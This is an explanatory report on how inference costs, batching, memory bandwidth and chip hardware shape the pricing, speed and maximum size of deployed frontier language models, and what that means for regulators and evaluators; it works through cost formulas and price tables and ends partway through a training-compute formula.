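# How inference costs shape which frontier AI models are deployed, and what that means for oversight

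## What running a large language model involves

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Developers first train the model, using a long computation to set the numbers inside it, and then run it to answer requests. Running the model is called inference. Every request takes time on expensive chips, so each one costs money, and for the largest models the cost is high enough to influence what developers do with them.

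Regulators and outside evaluators have to judge who will get a new model, in what form, and whether existing rules and tests will cover it. The cost of running the model affects all three. A developer short of chips may sell an expensive model to only a few customers or keep it for its own staff. It may also sell a smaller version, or limit how long the model works on each answer. Some laws classify models by the computing used to train them, which leaves out the computing used to answer questions. And a tester who allows a model very little computing per task may never see what it can do with more.

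In March 2026, a data leak exposed a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the draft described a tier larger than Opus, until then Anthropic's biggest, and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* reported that the draft also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic would make it much more efficient before any general release. An analyst reading these reports in March could expect a narrow release because of both the cybersecurity risks and the cost, but could not tell which mattered more to Anthropic.

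In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that reports a model's safety tests), Anthropic gave only one reason for not releasing the model generally, the jump in capabilities. In June, Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to an older model. Approved organisations got the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with some cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Quartz (2026) reported that ordinary subscribers would have Fable 5 at no extra charge for only about two weeks, and would then have to buy credits until supply caught up with demand. Anthropic therefore seems to have restricted access to the less guarded version because it was dangerous, and limited how much subscribers could use the guarded version because chips were in short supply.

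### Tokens, parameters and memory

A model processes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. For each token, a chip performs multiplications and additions using the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers set by training. This work is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Before a chip can calculate with a parameter, it has to fetch it from memory. The number of bytes it can read per second is its memory bandwidth, which has lagged behind arithmetic speed for years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips at one standard kind of arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Much of what follows in this report happens because chips can calculate faster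 than their memory can supply data.

Most large models whose design is public are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate blocks of parameters, called "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. A model's total parameters are all the numbers stored in it, and its active parameters are those used to compute any one token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and so activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) activate a similar share of their parameters.

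| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Using only a small share of the parameters for each token reduces the arithmetic, but as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out, the full set still has to sit in memory because any of them may be needed for the next token. An analyst who hears a single parameter count for a new model should therefore ask whether it is the total or the active count, since the two can differ by a factor of thirty.

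No single chip today can hold a model of this size, so developers run it on a scale-up system, a group of chips linked closely enough to act as one machine. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for its Kimi K3 model (Kimi, 2026).

### One request from start to finish

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example request to Kimi K2.6, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The user sends 8,000 tokens, about 6,000 words, and gets 1,000 tokens back. The model's trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up 500 gigabytes.

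The system begins with prefill, in which it reads the whole input at once. The chips fetch the weights from memory once and use them on all 8,000 tokens in parallel. They do so much arithmetic for each byte fetched that the speed of prefill depends on how fast they can do arithmetic. Prefill produces the KV cache ("KV" stands for keys and values), a stored record of the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process the same text again. For this request, the cache is about 280 megabytes.

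The model then writes the answer in a stage called decode, producing one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips must read weights again, along with the request's entire KV cache, and then add the new token's record to the cache. The system releases the cache only when the answer is complete, as *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* (2026) describes.

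At the rack's rated speed, the arithmetic for prefill takes about one millisecond, by Epoch AI's estimate. Reading the full set of weights 1,000 times takes close to 900 milliseconds. During decode, the arithmetic units mostly sit idle while the memory is busy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this imbalance as the central problem in designing chips for this work. The chip with the fastest arithmetic is therefore not necessarily the best one for inference, and comparing chips by FLOP per second alone can mislead.

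Latency is the time users wait for a response. Prefill delays the first token, and longer inputs make that delay longer. Decode then determines how quickly the remaining tokens arrive. Ma and Patterson note that developers often run the two stages on separate servers because they strain different parts of a chip.

The price lists follow the same pattern. For a million tokens, Kimi charges $3.00 for new input, $0.30 for input cached from an earlier request, and $15.00 for output. The 8,000 tokens in the example would cost 2.4 cents if new and about a quarter of a cent if cached, and the 1,000-token answer would cost 1.5 cents. Anthropic charges $10 for input and $50 for output for its Fable 5.1 model, the same five-to-one ratio. When Anthropic launched that model in September 2026, it also cut its charge for reusing already processed text by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new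 models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That cut matters most for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps and resend much of the same text at each step. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, since they include whatever margin the developer takes.

### Why developers serve many users at once

Commercial operators run large models for many users at once. The system groups requests into a batch and generates one token for each request per step. The number of requests in the batch is the batch size. In each step, the chips read the model's weights once for the whole batch, and *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) identifies this read as the work that the requests share. In online services, requests join and leave the batch between steps, so a new request doesn't have to wait for the others to finish.

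When Kimi K2.6 serves one user, the chips read only the active parameters for each token, about 16 gigabytes. When it serves 500 users together, their tokens use practically every expert, so the chips read all 500 gigabytes, but that is only one gigabyte per user.

Unlike the weights, the KV cache has to be read separately for each request, because each request has its own. At 8,000 tokens of text this hardly matters, because the 280-megabyte cache is well below the user's one-gigabyte share of the weights. At 128,000 tokens, which is common enough when an agent works on a large body of code, the cache grows proportionally, to about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips must read it for every token they produce for that user. With a little over a hundred such users, the chips have to read more data from the caches than from the entire model. Developers therefore work hard to shrink the cache. DeepSeek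 reports that at a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

Bigger batches also slow responses, since each step takes longer and every user in the batch waits for it. A developer can only fill a batch if enough people are using the model. A model restricted to a few dozen partners may cost more per token to run than the same model on general sale, because its machines are underused. An evaluator who runs a handful of tests on an open model using rented chips has the same problem, so their bill is not a good measure of what the developer pays.

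### Paid once and paid every time

Training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train a model, is a one-off expense. The developer pays it before serving any customers, and it doesn't change with the number of requests the model later answers, whereas inference costs grow with use. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) compares the traditional economics of language models to those of software, where development is expensive but each further customer adds comparatively little cost, which rewards low prices and wide release.

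That comparison has weakened as use has grown. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) judged that the cumulative cost of running models had matched, and in some cases passed, the initial cost of training them. Ma and Patterson go further and say that the cost of inference determines whether a model is economically viable. They work at Google, which designs its own AI chips, and their paper argues for new inference hardware, so they have some interest in the problem looking severe. But Anthropic's rationing of Fable 5 fits their account. Epoch AI thinks developers may reserve their largest models for the most productive work, such as coding, and serve everyone else with smaller ones.

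### Bigger models and longer reasoning

Until 2024, the main way to get a more capable model was to train a bigger one on more data. A bigger model costs more to train, and every token it generates also costs more, even in answers to trivial questions.

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which introduced a different way to increase a model's capability. Before answering, o1 writes reasoning tokens, in which it works through the problem, tries approaches and corrects mistakes. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that accuracy rose steadily with the time the model spent thinking and with the amount of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems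 on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem.

The jump from 12% to 74% reflects both o1's extra training and its use of more computation on each problem. Other figures in the announcement separate the two better. When OpenAI had o1 answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 83%. With 1,000 answers per problem and a trained scoring function to choose among them, it reached 93%. The model stayed the same in these tests, and almost all the additional spending was on inference. Raising the score by 19 percentage points, from 74% to 93%, took 1,000 times as many answers.

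Developers now offer reasoning as an adjustable setting. DeepSeek (2026) lists three modes for its V4 models, from quick replies with no visible thinking to "extended reasoning at maximum capacity". The setting controls reasoning effort, which is how many reasoning tokens the model uses. An inference budget is the number of tokens or amount of money that a model may use on a task or test. Forethought notes that a user can use a thousand times the normal amount on one deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else, which is impossible with a bigger model.

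Chips process reasoning tokens like any others, though. Each one takes a decode step, lengthens the cache and adds to the wait. If Kimi K3 wrote 20,000 reasoning tokens before its 1,000-token answer, and Kimi billed them as output, the answer would cost 31.5 cents instead of 1.5 cents. More reasoning also doesn't always make up for a smaller model. In DeepSeek's own tests, the smaller V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it had a larger thinking budget, but stayed behind on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. The knowledge gap is unsurprising, because reasoning can't recover facts the model never stored.

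### Post-training, distillation and compute thresholds

Pre-training, a model's first round of training on large amounts of text, produces a model that continues text well but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training is all the training after that, including the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. For V4, DeepSeek post-trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them.

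Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability but still costs little to run, so a developer can profit from the larger model without ever selling it. A new product may owe much of its ability to a larger model that no outsider has tested.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement places duties on a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Forethought explains that such thresholds are meant to single out the few potentially dangerous systems while exempting most models. The count covers only training, so it would be the same for o1 whether the model generated one answer per problem and scored 74% or generated a thousand and scored 93%.

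## Estimating the cost and speed of a token

An outsider can estimate what a token costs from five numbers: how many parameters the model has, how many bytes each parameter takes, how fast the chip calculates, how fast it reads its memory, and how much it costs to rent. Erdil combines the first four into a formula for the time per token, and the rental price converts that time into a cost. The estimate can easily be off by a factor of several. But even a rough estimate is useful, because the cost of running the same model on the same chip can vary by a factor of 300 depending on the number of users.

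### One chip

The simplest case is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, running on a single chip with texts so short that the KV cache hardly matters. In each decode step, the chip reads every parameter once. It also does two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each request in the batch. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two.

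- Reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth
- Arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP per second
- Time per token = the larger of the two
- Cost per token = time per token × rent ÷ batch size

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Suppose it runs on an Nvidia H100 rented at $2 an hour, which Nvidia rates at 3.35 terabytes of memory reads and about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. For a lone user, each token requires reading all 16 gigabytes, which takes 4.8 milliseconds, and doing arithmetic that takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. The user gets about 210 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost $2.65.

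A second user adds almost nothing to the bill, because the chip has to read the parameters anyway. The batch can grow until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting the two times equal gives the best batch size:

Best batch = bytes per parameter × FLOP per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The parameter count cancels out, so the best batch size for an H100 at 16 bits is about 295 whether the model is large or small. With 295 users, each still gets 210 tokens per second, but a million tokens now cost 0.9 cents, about 300 times less than with a single user. Serving half as many users doubles the cost per token without making answers faster. Above 295 users, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stays the same.

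### More chips and the speed limit

Splitting the model over several chips shortens the reading time, since each chip reads only its own share of the parameters. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes time however little data it carries. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and one microsecond for a message to pass between neighbouring chips. With *n* chips in a square grid, each exchange runs along a row or column of √*n* chips. Let *D* be the number of layers × 4 × 1 microsecond, and *R* the time one chip would need to read the whole model. Then, at the best batch size:

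Time per token = 2*D*(√*n* − 1) + *R* ÷ *n*

Adding chips shrinks the reading term and increases the communication term, so speed peaks at *n* = (*R* ÷ *D*)^(2/3) chips. For the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 8B, *R* is about 4,800 microseconds and *D*, with 32 layers, is 128 microseconds, so the model runs fastest on 11 chips. Reading then takes 0.43 milliseconds and communication 0.60, for a total of about one millisecond per token, or a little under 1,000 tokens per second. On 44 chips, reading would take only 0.11 milliseconds, but communication would take 1.44, and the speed would drop to about 645 tokens per second.

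The limit falls as model size increases in Erdil's figures for larger dense models and GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures are based on an unconfirmed report about its design.

| Model | Chips at the fastest setting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed design) | 173 | 56 |

In this version of the calculation, running at the fastest setting costs surprisingly little, about three times the arithmetic minimum per token. Communication takes nearly twice as long as reading at that setting, and arithmetic takes exactly as long as reading at the best batch size, so the chips calculate for about a third of each step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the cost is 2.4 times the minimum, or 2.2 cents per million tokens, and the multiple gets closer to three as models grow.

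Erdil points out that no real service is that cheap at top speed, because the links between chips can carry only so much data, a limit the calculation so far ignores. The amount they have to carry grows with the batch size. On an eight-chip H100 server, a batch of 100 requests per chip can add 16 microseconds to each exchange, far more than the one microsecond per hop assumed above. A provider that wants speed therefore has to run smaller batches, so fewer users share the cost of each memory read. Nvidia's communication software also needs about 7 microseconds to start an exchange. With 128 exchanges per token, that delay alone would cut the 8-billion-parameter model's limit to a little over 500 tokens per second. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 400.

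For the fastest possible service, the delay between chips matters more than memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth shortens the minimum time per token by about 20%, while halving the delay shortens it by almost 40%. Erdil also derives a simple rule for dense models, that the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count. Google measured 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds on its own chips for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which fits the rule well. An analyst who knows the speed of one dense model can use the rule to guess the speed of another on the same hardware, but should not apply it to a mixture-of-experts model.

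### A trillion parameters on one rack

The formula needs two changes for the largest models. For a mixture-of-experts model with a large batch, the arithmetic term uses the active parameters and the reading term uses the total. For longer texts, the reading term must also include the KV cache. Epoch AI makes both changes for the Kimi K2.6 request described earlier, with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each second, the rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit FLOP and read 576 terabytes from memory. For a batch of *B* users, processing one complete request from each user takes the following times, in milliseconds.

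| Stage | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
| Decode | 0.3 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |

Arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode at any batch size, just as with a single request. Epoch AI gives two values for the decode arithmetic, first 0.3 milliseconds per user and later 0.5. Multiplying 1,000 tokens by the active parameters takes 0.09 milliseconds per user. Attention, which compares each new token with everything in the KV cache, takes another 0.19 milliseconds with the 61 layers and 64 attention heads in Kimi's published design. The total is 0.28 milliseconds, so 0.3 is the better value.

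A rack that finished one stage before starting the next would leave its arithmetic units mostly idle during decode. Operators avoid this with chunked prefill, processing pieces of the next batch's input while memory is busy with the current batch's output. The total time is then the larger of the two column sums, 1.3 × *B* for arithmetic or 869 + 0.5 × *B* for memory. The two are equal at about 1,090 users. (Epoch AI, using 0.5 for decode, gets 869.) Up to that point, each additional user makes tokens cheaper. Beyond it, output stays at about 770,000 tokens per second and users only wait longer.

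A rule of thumb for decode alone gives a very different number. In *Reiner Pope*, a lecture that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in April 2026, Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, puts the best batch size at 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. For Kimi K2.6, which activates 32 billion of its trillion parameters, that would be about 9,400 users. Pope's rule leaves out attention and prefill, and with 8,000 input tokens per request, these use up the spare computing capacity at a much smaller batch size. Any estimate of the best batch size should therefore state the request length.

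Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match its own output. Each correct prediction saves the large model one full read of its weights. Checking several tokens at once takes more arithmetic, so the method raises output only while memory is the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that good versions triple decode output at a given batch size. Prefill doesn't get faster, so the overall improvement is 1.6- to 2-fold.

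All these figures assume that chips run at their rated speeds, which they don't in practice. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design, and found that the formula overestimated output five-fold on average. It then fitted three corrections to the measurements: the chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed, they reach 30% of their rated bandwidth, and every decode step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The low bandwidth figure partly reflects communication between chips, which the formula leaves out.

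With the corrections, Epoch AI's estimate for one rack fell from about 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. The estimate is still an extrapolation, because the largest runs in the data used far fewer chips than a full rack. It also assumes each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, about the speed of Kimi's own service.

Suppose a GB200 chip rents for $4 an hour, twice Erdil's rate for an H100. The rack then costs $288 an hour, or 8 cents a second. At 400,000 tokens per second, a million output tokens cost 20 cents, including reading the 8 million input tokens that go with them.

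### Long inputs, long reasoning and agents

Epoch AI scales the estimate up to all of the roughly 48,000 GB200 and similar GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. If these racks served only Kimi K2.6, their combined output would depend heavily on input length.

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | World output (tokens per second) | Cost per million output tokens at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
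| 8,000 | 20 billion | $0.19 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | $0.64 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | $7.70 |

When the input grows 16-fold, output falls 40-fold. Most of the fall comes from prefill, where attention compares every input token with the ones before it, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the input length. By 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at a batch size of 130 users, down from 869.

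The last row probably underestimates throughput for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent can usually reuse a stored KV cache and skip most of the prefill. It still has to read the cache during decode. If the whole input were already cached, the same formula, with its three corrections and no speculative decoding, would give roughly 28,000 tokens per second for one rack. That is nearly three times the throughput without a stored cache, but only about a fifteenth of the throughput with 8,000-token inputs. Agents with long histories therefore remain expensive to serve even when the developer caches as much as it can.

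Long reasoning starts out cheaper because the input may be short, but the cache grows as the model writes. If a model writes 100,000 reasoning tokens after an 8,000-token question, its cache holds 58,000 tokens on average, about seven times as many as in the original example. At 35 tokens per second, writing those 100,000 tokens takes 48 minutes, which gives some users a reason to pay for speed.

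### Why faster tokens cost more

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell some of their models at several speeds. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for users of its coding tool, describes the fast setting as the same model configured to put speed before cost, with output up to 2.5 times as fast. An Anthropic developer page, also titled *Fast mode*, adds that the gain is mainly in output speed and not in the wait for the first token, so the speedup is mostly in decode.

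Pope's explanation is batch size. A smaller batch makes each step shorter, but fewer people share the cost of the rack. Epoch AI's formula and corrections let us quantify this tradeoff. For Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token inputs and a batch size of *B*, the time in milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens is 5,000 plus the larger of 1.3 × *B* ÷ 0.65 and (869 + 0.5 × *B*) ÷ 0.30. Choosing a speed therefore determines the batch size, which determines the cost per token.

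| Tokens per second for each user | Users per rack | Tokens per second for the rack | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 11,800 | 412,000 | $0.19 |
| 87.5 | 2,100 | 185,000 | $0.43 |
| 110 | 720 | 79,000 | $1.02 |
| 120 | 260 | 31,000 | $2.55 |

Generating tokens 2.5 times faster costs 2.2 times as much. Beyond that, the cost rises steeply, because each step takes 5 milliseconds of fixed delay plus 2.9 milliseconds to read the weights, however few users there are. Together, these limit speed to about 127 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, which this table leaves out, raises that limit by producing several tokens per step.

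Current list prices, in dollars per million tokens, follow a similar pattern. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Model and speed | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | $16 | $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, batch | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fast | $16 | $80 |
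| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast until 28 February 2027 | $24 | $120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast from 1 March 2027 | $48 | $240 |

Both companies charge double for fast service, which is close to the factor of 2.2 in the calculation. The match may be a coincidence, since neither company publishes the design of its models. Anthropic's price also didn't match at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported a launch price of six times the standard rate for Claude Opus 4.6, with the same 2.5-fold speed-up. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run fast mode or accepted a smaller margin, and the price list doesn't show which.

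Different hardware can change the speed limit. The chipmaker Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights in memory on the wafer, where they can be read much faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest provider using GPUs (ordinary AI chips such as Nvidia's) and 23 times the median, which implies speeds of about 146 and 43 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, also on Cerebras chips. A speed limit calculated for Nvidia racks is therefore not a limit on what a developer can offer.

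### Discounts for waiting and for repeated text

Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* describes a 50% discount for requests that may take up to 24 hours, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same discount.

Larger batches explain only a small part of it. If users accepted any delay, the rack in the Kimi example could keep adding users until its total output approached 500,000 tokens per second, but this would cut the cost per token by less than a fifth compared with serving each user at 35 tokens per second. Pope makes the same argument about a hypothetical slow mode. Once the batch is large, reading the weights adds almost nothing to the cost per user, but each request still needs its own arithmetic and cache reads.

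The rest of the discount is more likely given in return for flexibility. A developer has to own or rent enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, and it can use the idle ones at quieter times for work that can wait. OpenAI's newer discounts fit this explanation. It takes 30% off background requests when it has up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off when it has up to eight. A longer window makes it more likely that some chips will be free.

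Cached input tokens are cheaper than new ones because a stored KV cache lets the provider skip their prefill. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. Storing the cache takes up memory, so Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice that price for an hour.

Caching saves agents a lot of money. Suppose an agent sends the same 100,000 tokens of code with each of 50 calls to Fable 5.2. Without a cache, that input costs $40. With a cache, it costs $1.00 on the first call, at Anthropic's usual rate for five-minute storage, and a total of $0.98 on the other 49, as long as calls are never more than five minutes apart. An evaluator who budgets for an agent test at the full input price could overestimate this part of the bill twenty-fold. Switching between fast and standard mode during a task reduces the savings, because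 each mode keeps a separate cache.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a price as a cost. Anthropic made cached text 75% cheaper with Fable 5.1 but kept the input and output prices of Fable 5, as Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) shows. Google has announced that the prices of one of its Gemini services will double on 1 January 2027, but this doesn't mean its chips will become half as efficient. Companies also charge differently for the same physical cost. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% when a request to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one, so revenue from short requests may subsidize long ones.

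Epoch AI gives the price of Kimi K2.6 as $4.00 per million output tokens and guesses that Moonshot sells it close to cost, but the estimate above was only about 20 cents. Moonshot may make a good profit, or its costs may be higher than estimated because it uses older chips, leaves many of them idle, or handles much longer requests than the example assumes. With 128,000 tokens of new input, the estimated cost was $7.70, so a mixture of short and long requests could bring the average up to the list price.

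Idle capacity is harder to see from outside, and it can matter more than anything in the formula. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, the blogger mlechner put the rent of an H100 in February 2026 at a little over $1 an hour on a three-year contract and $6.88 an hour on demand from Amazon. The contract only pays off if the chip is busy, because at $1 an hour and 20% use, each useful hour costs $5. Large developers can fill quiet hours with training and research, but a company serving one model to its own staff usually can't.

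A restricted release has the same problem. If only 100 people are using Kimi K2.6 on a full rack, the formula gives a cost of about $6.50 per million output tokens, more than thirty times the cost at full load. A developer could reduce this by using fewer chips or by letting its own researchers share the machines. An outsider estimating the cost of a restricted model should first ask how many people use it at once.

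For closed models, the biggest unknown is the design. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rarely publish the number of parameters, the share that is active, or the number of bits per parameter, and the formula needs all three. Cost can instead be estimated from the price, but that requires guessing the profit margin. Epoch AI notes that the price per output token is 7.5 times as high for GPT-5.5 as for Kimi K2.6. Assuming Moonshot has no margin, GPT-5.5 costs 3.75 times as much to run if OpenAI's margin is 50% of its price, but only 1.5 times as much if it is 80%.

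It is safer to calculate the cost twice, once with a low guess for each unknown and once with a high guess. For example, a closed model might have between 50 and 200 billion active parameters, stored at either 4 or 8 bits. The high parameter count requires four times as much arithmetic per token as the low one, and chips do 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of 4-bit, so the high cost estimate is eight times the low one. A regulator could still use a range as wide as $1 to $8 per million tokens to reject a claim that the model costs $100 per million tokens to run at full load.

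## Estimating how large a model the hardware can serve

A developer's machines limit how large a model it can sell. A large batch uses nearly every expert, so each decode step takes longer as the model's total parameter count grows. If the count is too high, users wait too long for each token. An analyst who knows which chips a developer uses can therefore estimate a rough upper limit on model size, even if the developer publishes nothing about the model's design.

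### A worked ceiling for GB200 racks

A chip reads its memory stacks in parallel, so reading one full stack takes as long as reading the whole rack's memory. On a GB200 rack, each stack holds 24 gigabytes and supplies about one terabyte per second, so reading the rack's full 13.8 terabytes takes about 24 milliseconds.

Suppose weights fill half of this memory and KV caches the other half, and the developer wants each user to get 80 tokens per second. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass through the model, each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. A single rack needs only 24 milliseconds per pass, 12 for the weights and 12 for the caches.

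The developer can use the spare time to serve a larger model by chaining racks into a pipeline. The first rack holds the model's early layers, the next rack holds later ones, and each token passes through the racks in turn. Every added rack means another 12 milliseconds of reading weights. The caches still take only 12 milliseconds in total, because a pipeline of *N* racks works on *N* groups of users at once, and each rack reads only the caches of the group it is currently serving. If *T* is the time for a full read:

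Time per pass = *T* × (*N* + 1) ÷ 2

Two GB200 racks take 36 milliseconds per pass, which gives 83 tokens per second. Three racks take 48 milliseconds, which gives 62 tokens per second and misses the target. Two racks have 13.8 terabytes for weights, enough for about 27 trillion parameters at half a byte each.

The same steps give a ceiling for other Nvidia systems.

| System | Memory (terabytes) | Full read (milliseconds) | Systems in pipeline | Ceiling (parameters) |
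|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 chips | 0.64 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server, 8 chips | 1.15 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 13.8 | 24 | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20.7 | 36 | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack, 72 chips | 20.7 | 13 | 4 | 83 trillion |

The jump from 1.3 to 27 trillion comes mostly from linking more chips. In the lecture that Patel published, Pope explains that all the chips in a scale-up system read their shares of the weights simultaneously, whereas the racks in a pipeline read theirs one after another. A pipeline therefore adds room for weights but doesn't make reading them faster. It doesn't increase the cache space per user either, because adding racks also increases the number of users being served at once.

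The GB300's lower ceiling is misleading. Its racks have more memory than GB200 racks but the same bandwidth, so when weights fill half of each rack, reading them leaves too little time for a second rack. A developer could leave some of the memory empty and serve the same 27 trillion parameters. Rubin racks have as much memory as GB300 racks and read it almost three times as fast. Pope puts the Rubin read time closer to 15 milliseconds, which still allows four racks.

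### How much the ceiling moves

The ceiling depends heavily on the speed target. At 40 tokens per second, five GB200 racks fit in the pipeline and the ceiling rises to 69 trillion parameters. Storing weights at 8 bits instead of 4 halves the ceiling. Without speculative decoding, each pass at 80 tokens per second can take at most 12.5 milliseconds, and the ceiling drops to about 7 trillion.

These figures assume that memory runs at its rated speed and that data moves between racks instantly. Pope guesses that each hop between racks takes a few milliseconds, and the two-rack GB200 pipeline has only 1.5 milliseconds to spare. Memory speed matters more. Epoch AI's corrections from the previous section (30% of rated bandwidth and a fixed 5 milliseconds per step) lower the GB200 ceiling at 80 tokens per second to close to 6 trillion parameters, if weights and caches still share the reading time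 equally. At Kimi's speed of about 35 tokens per second, the corrected ceiling is 14 trillion. The corrections may be too harsh for a full rack, since they come from much smaller groups of chips. For a current closed model on GB200 racks, 27 trillion is best treated as the most the hardware could allow at that speed.

### Why a much bigger model can cost only a little more

Once a system is large enough to hold a model comfortably, adding total parameters raises the cost of serving it surprisingly little. For example, suppose a GB200 rack can serve either a model with 1 trillion total parameters or one with 10 trillion, both with the same number of active parameters. Each user has 128,000 tokens of text and a 4.5-gigabyte cache, as in the Kimi example. The smaller model's weights take up 0.5 terabytes, leaving room for about 2,960 users, while the larger model's take up 5 terabytes, leaving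 room for about 1,960. The rack reads its full memory in 24 milliseconds in both cases, but fewer users share each read with the larger model, so it costs only about 50% more per output token. Prefill costs about the same for both because they have the same number of active parameters.

The larger model would be impractical on older hardware. With half of each server's memory reserved for weights, it would need a pipeline of 16 H100 servers. At rated speeds, each user would get about 18 tokens per second, compared with 125 on the GB200 rack.

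Active parameters cost more to add, because each one adds arithmetic to every token. The cache also grows, but only roughly with the square root of the active parameter count, or more slowly. A hypothetical 2028 model might have 240 trillion total and 7.9 trillion active parameters, compared with 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active for a 2026 model. That is 24 times the total parameters but only six times the active ones. If Rubin chips cut the cost of arithmetic by a factor of 1.8, an input token would cost 3.3 times as much. A developer that charges $10 per million input tokens today could keep the same margin by charging $33 for the larger model.

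### What developers can afford to train

A model can also fall well short of the ceiling because the developer lacks the computing to train anything bigger. For a given amount of training compute, there is a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. Meta's work on Llama 3 suggests about 40 tokens of text per parameter for a dense model. Experiments with mixture-of-experts models suggest roughly three times as many per active parameter when one parameter in eight is active. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so:

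Training compute = 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters)

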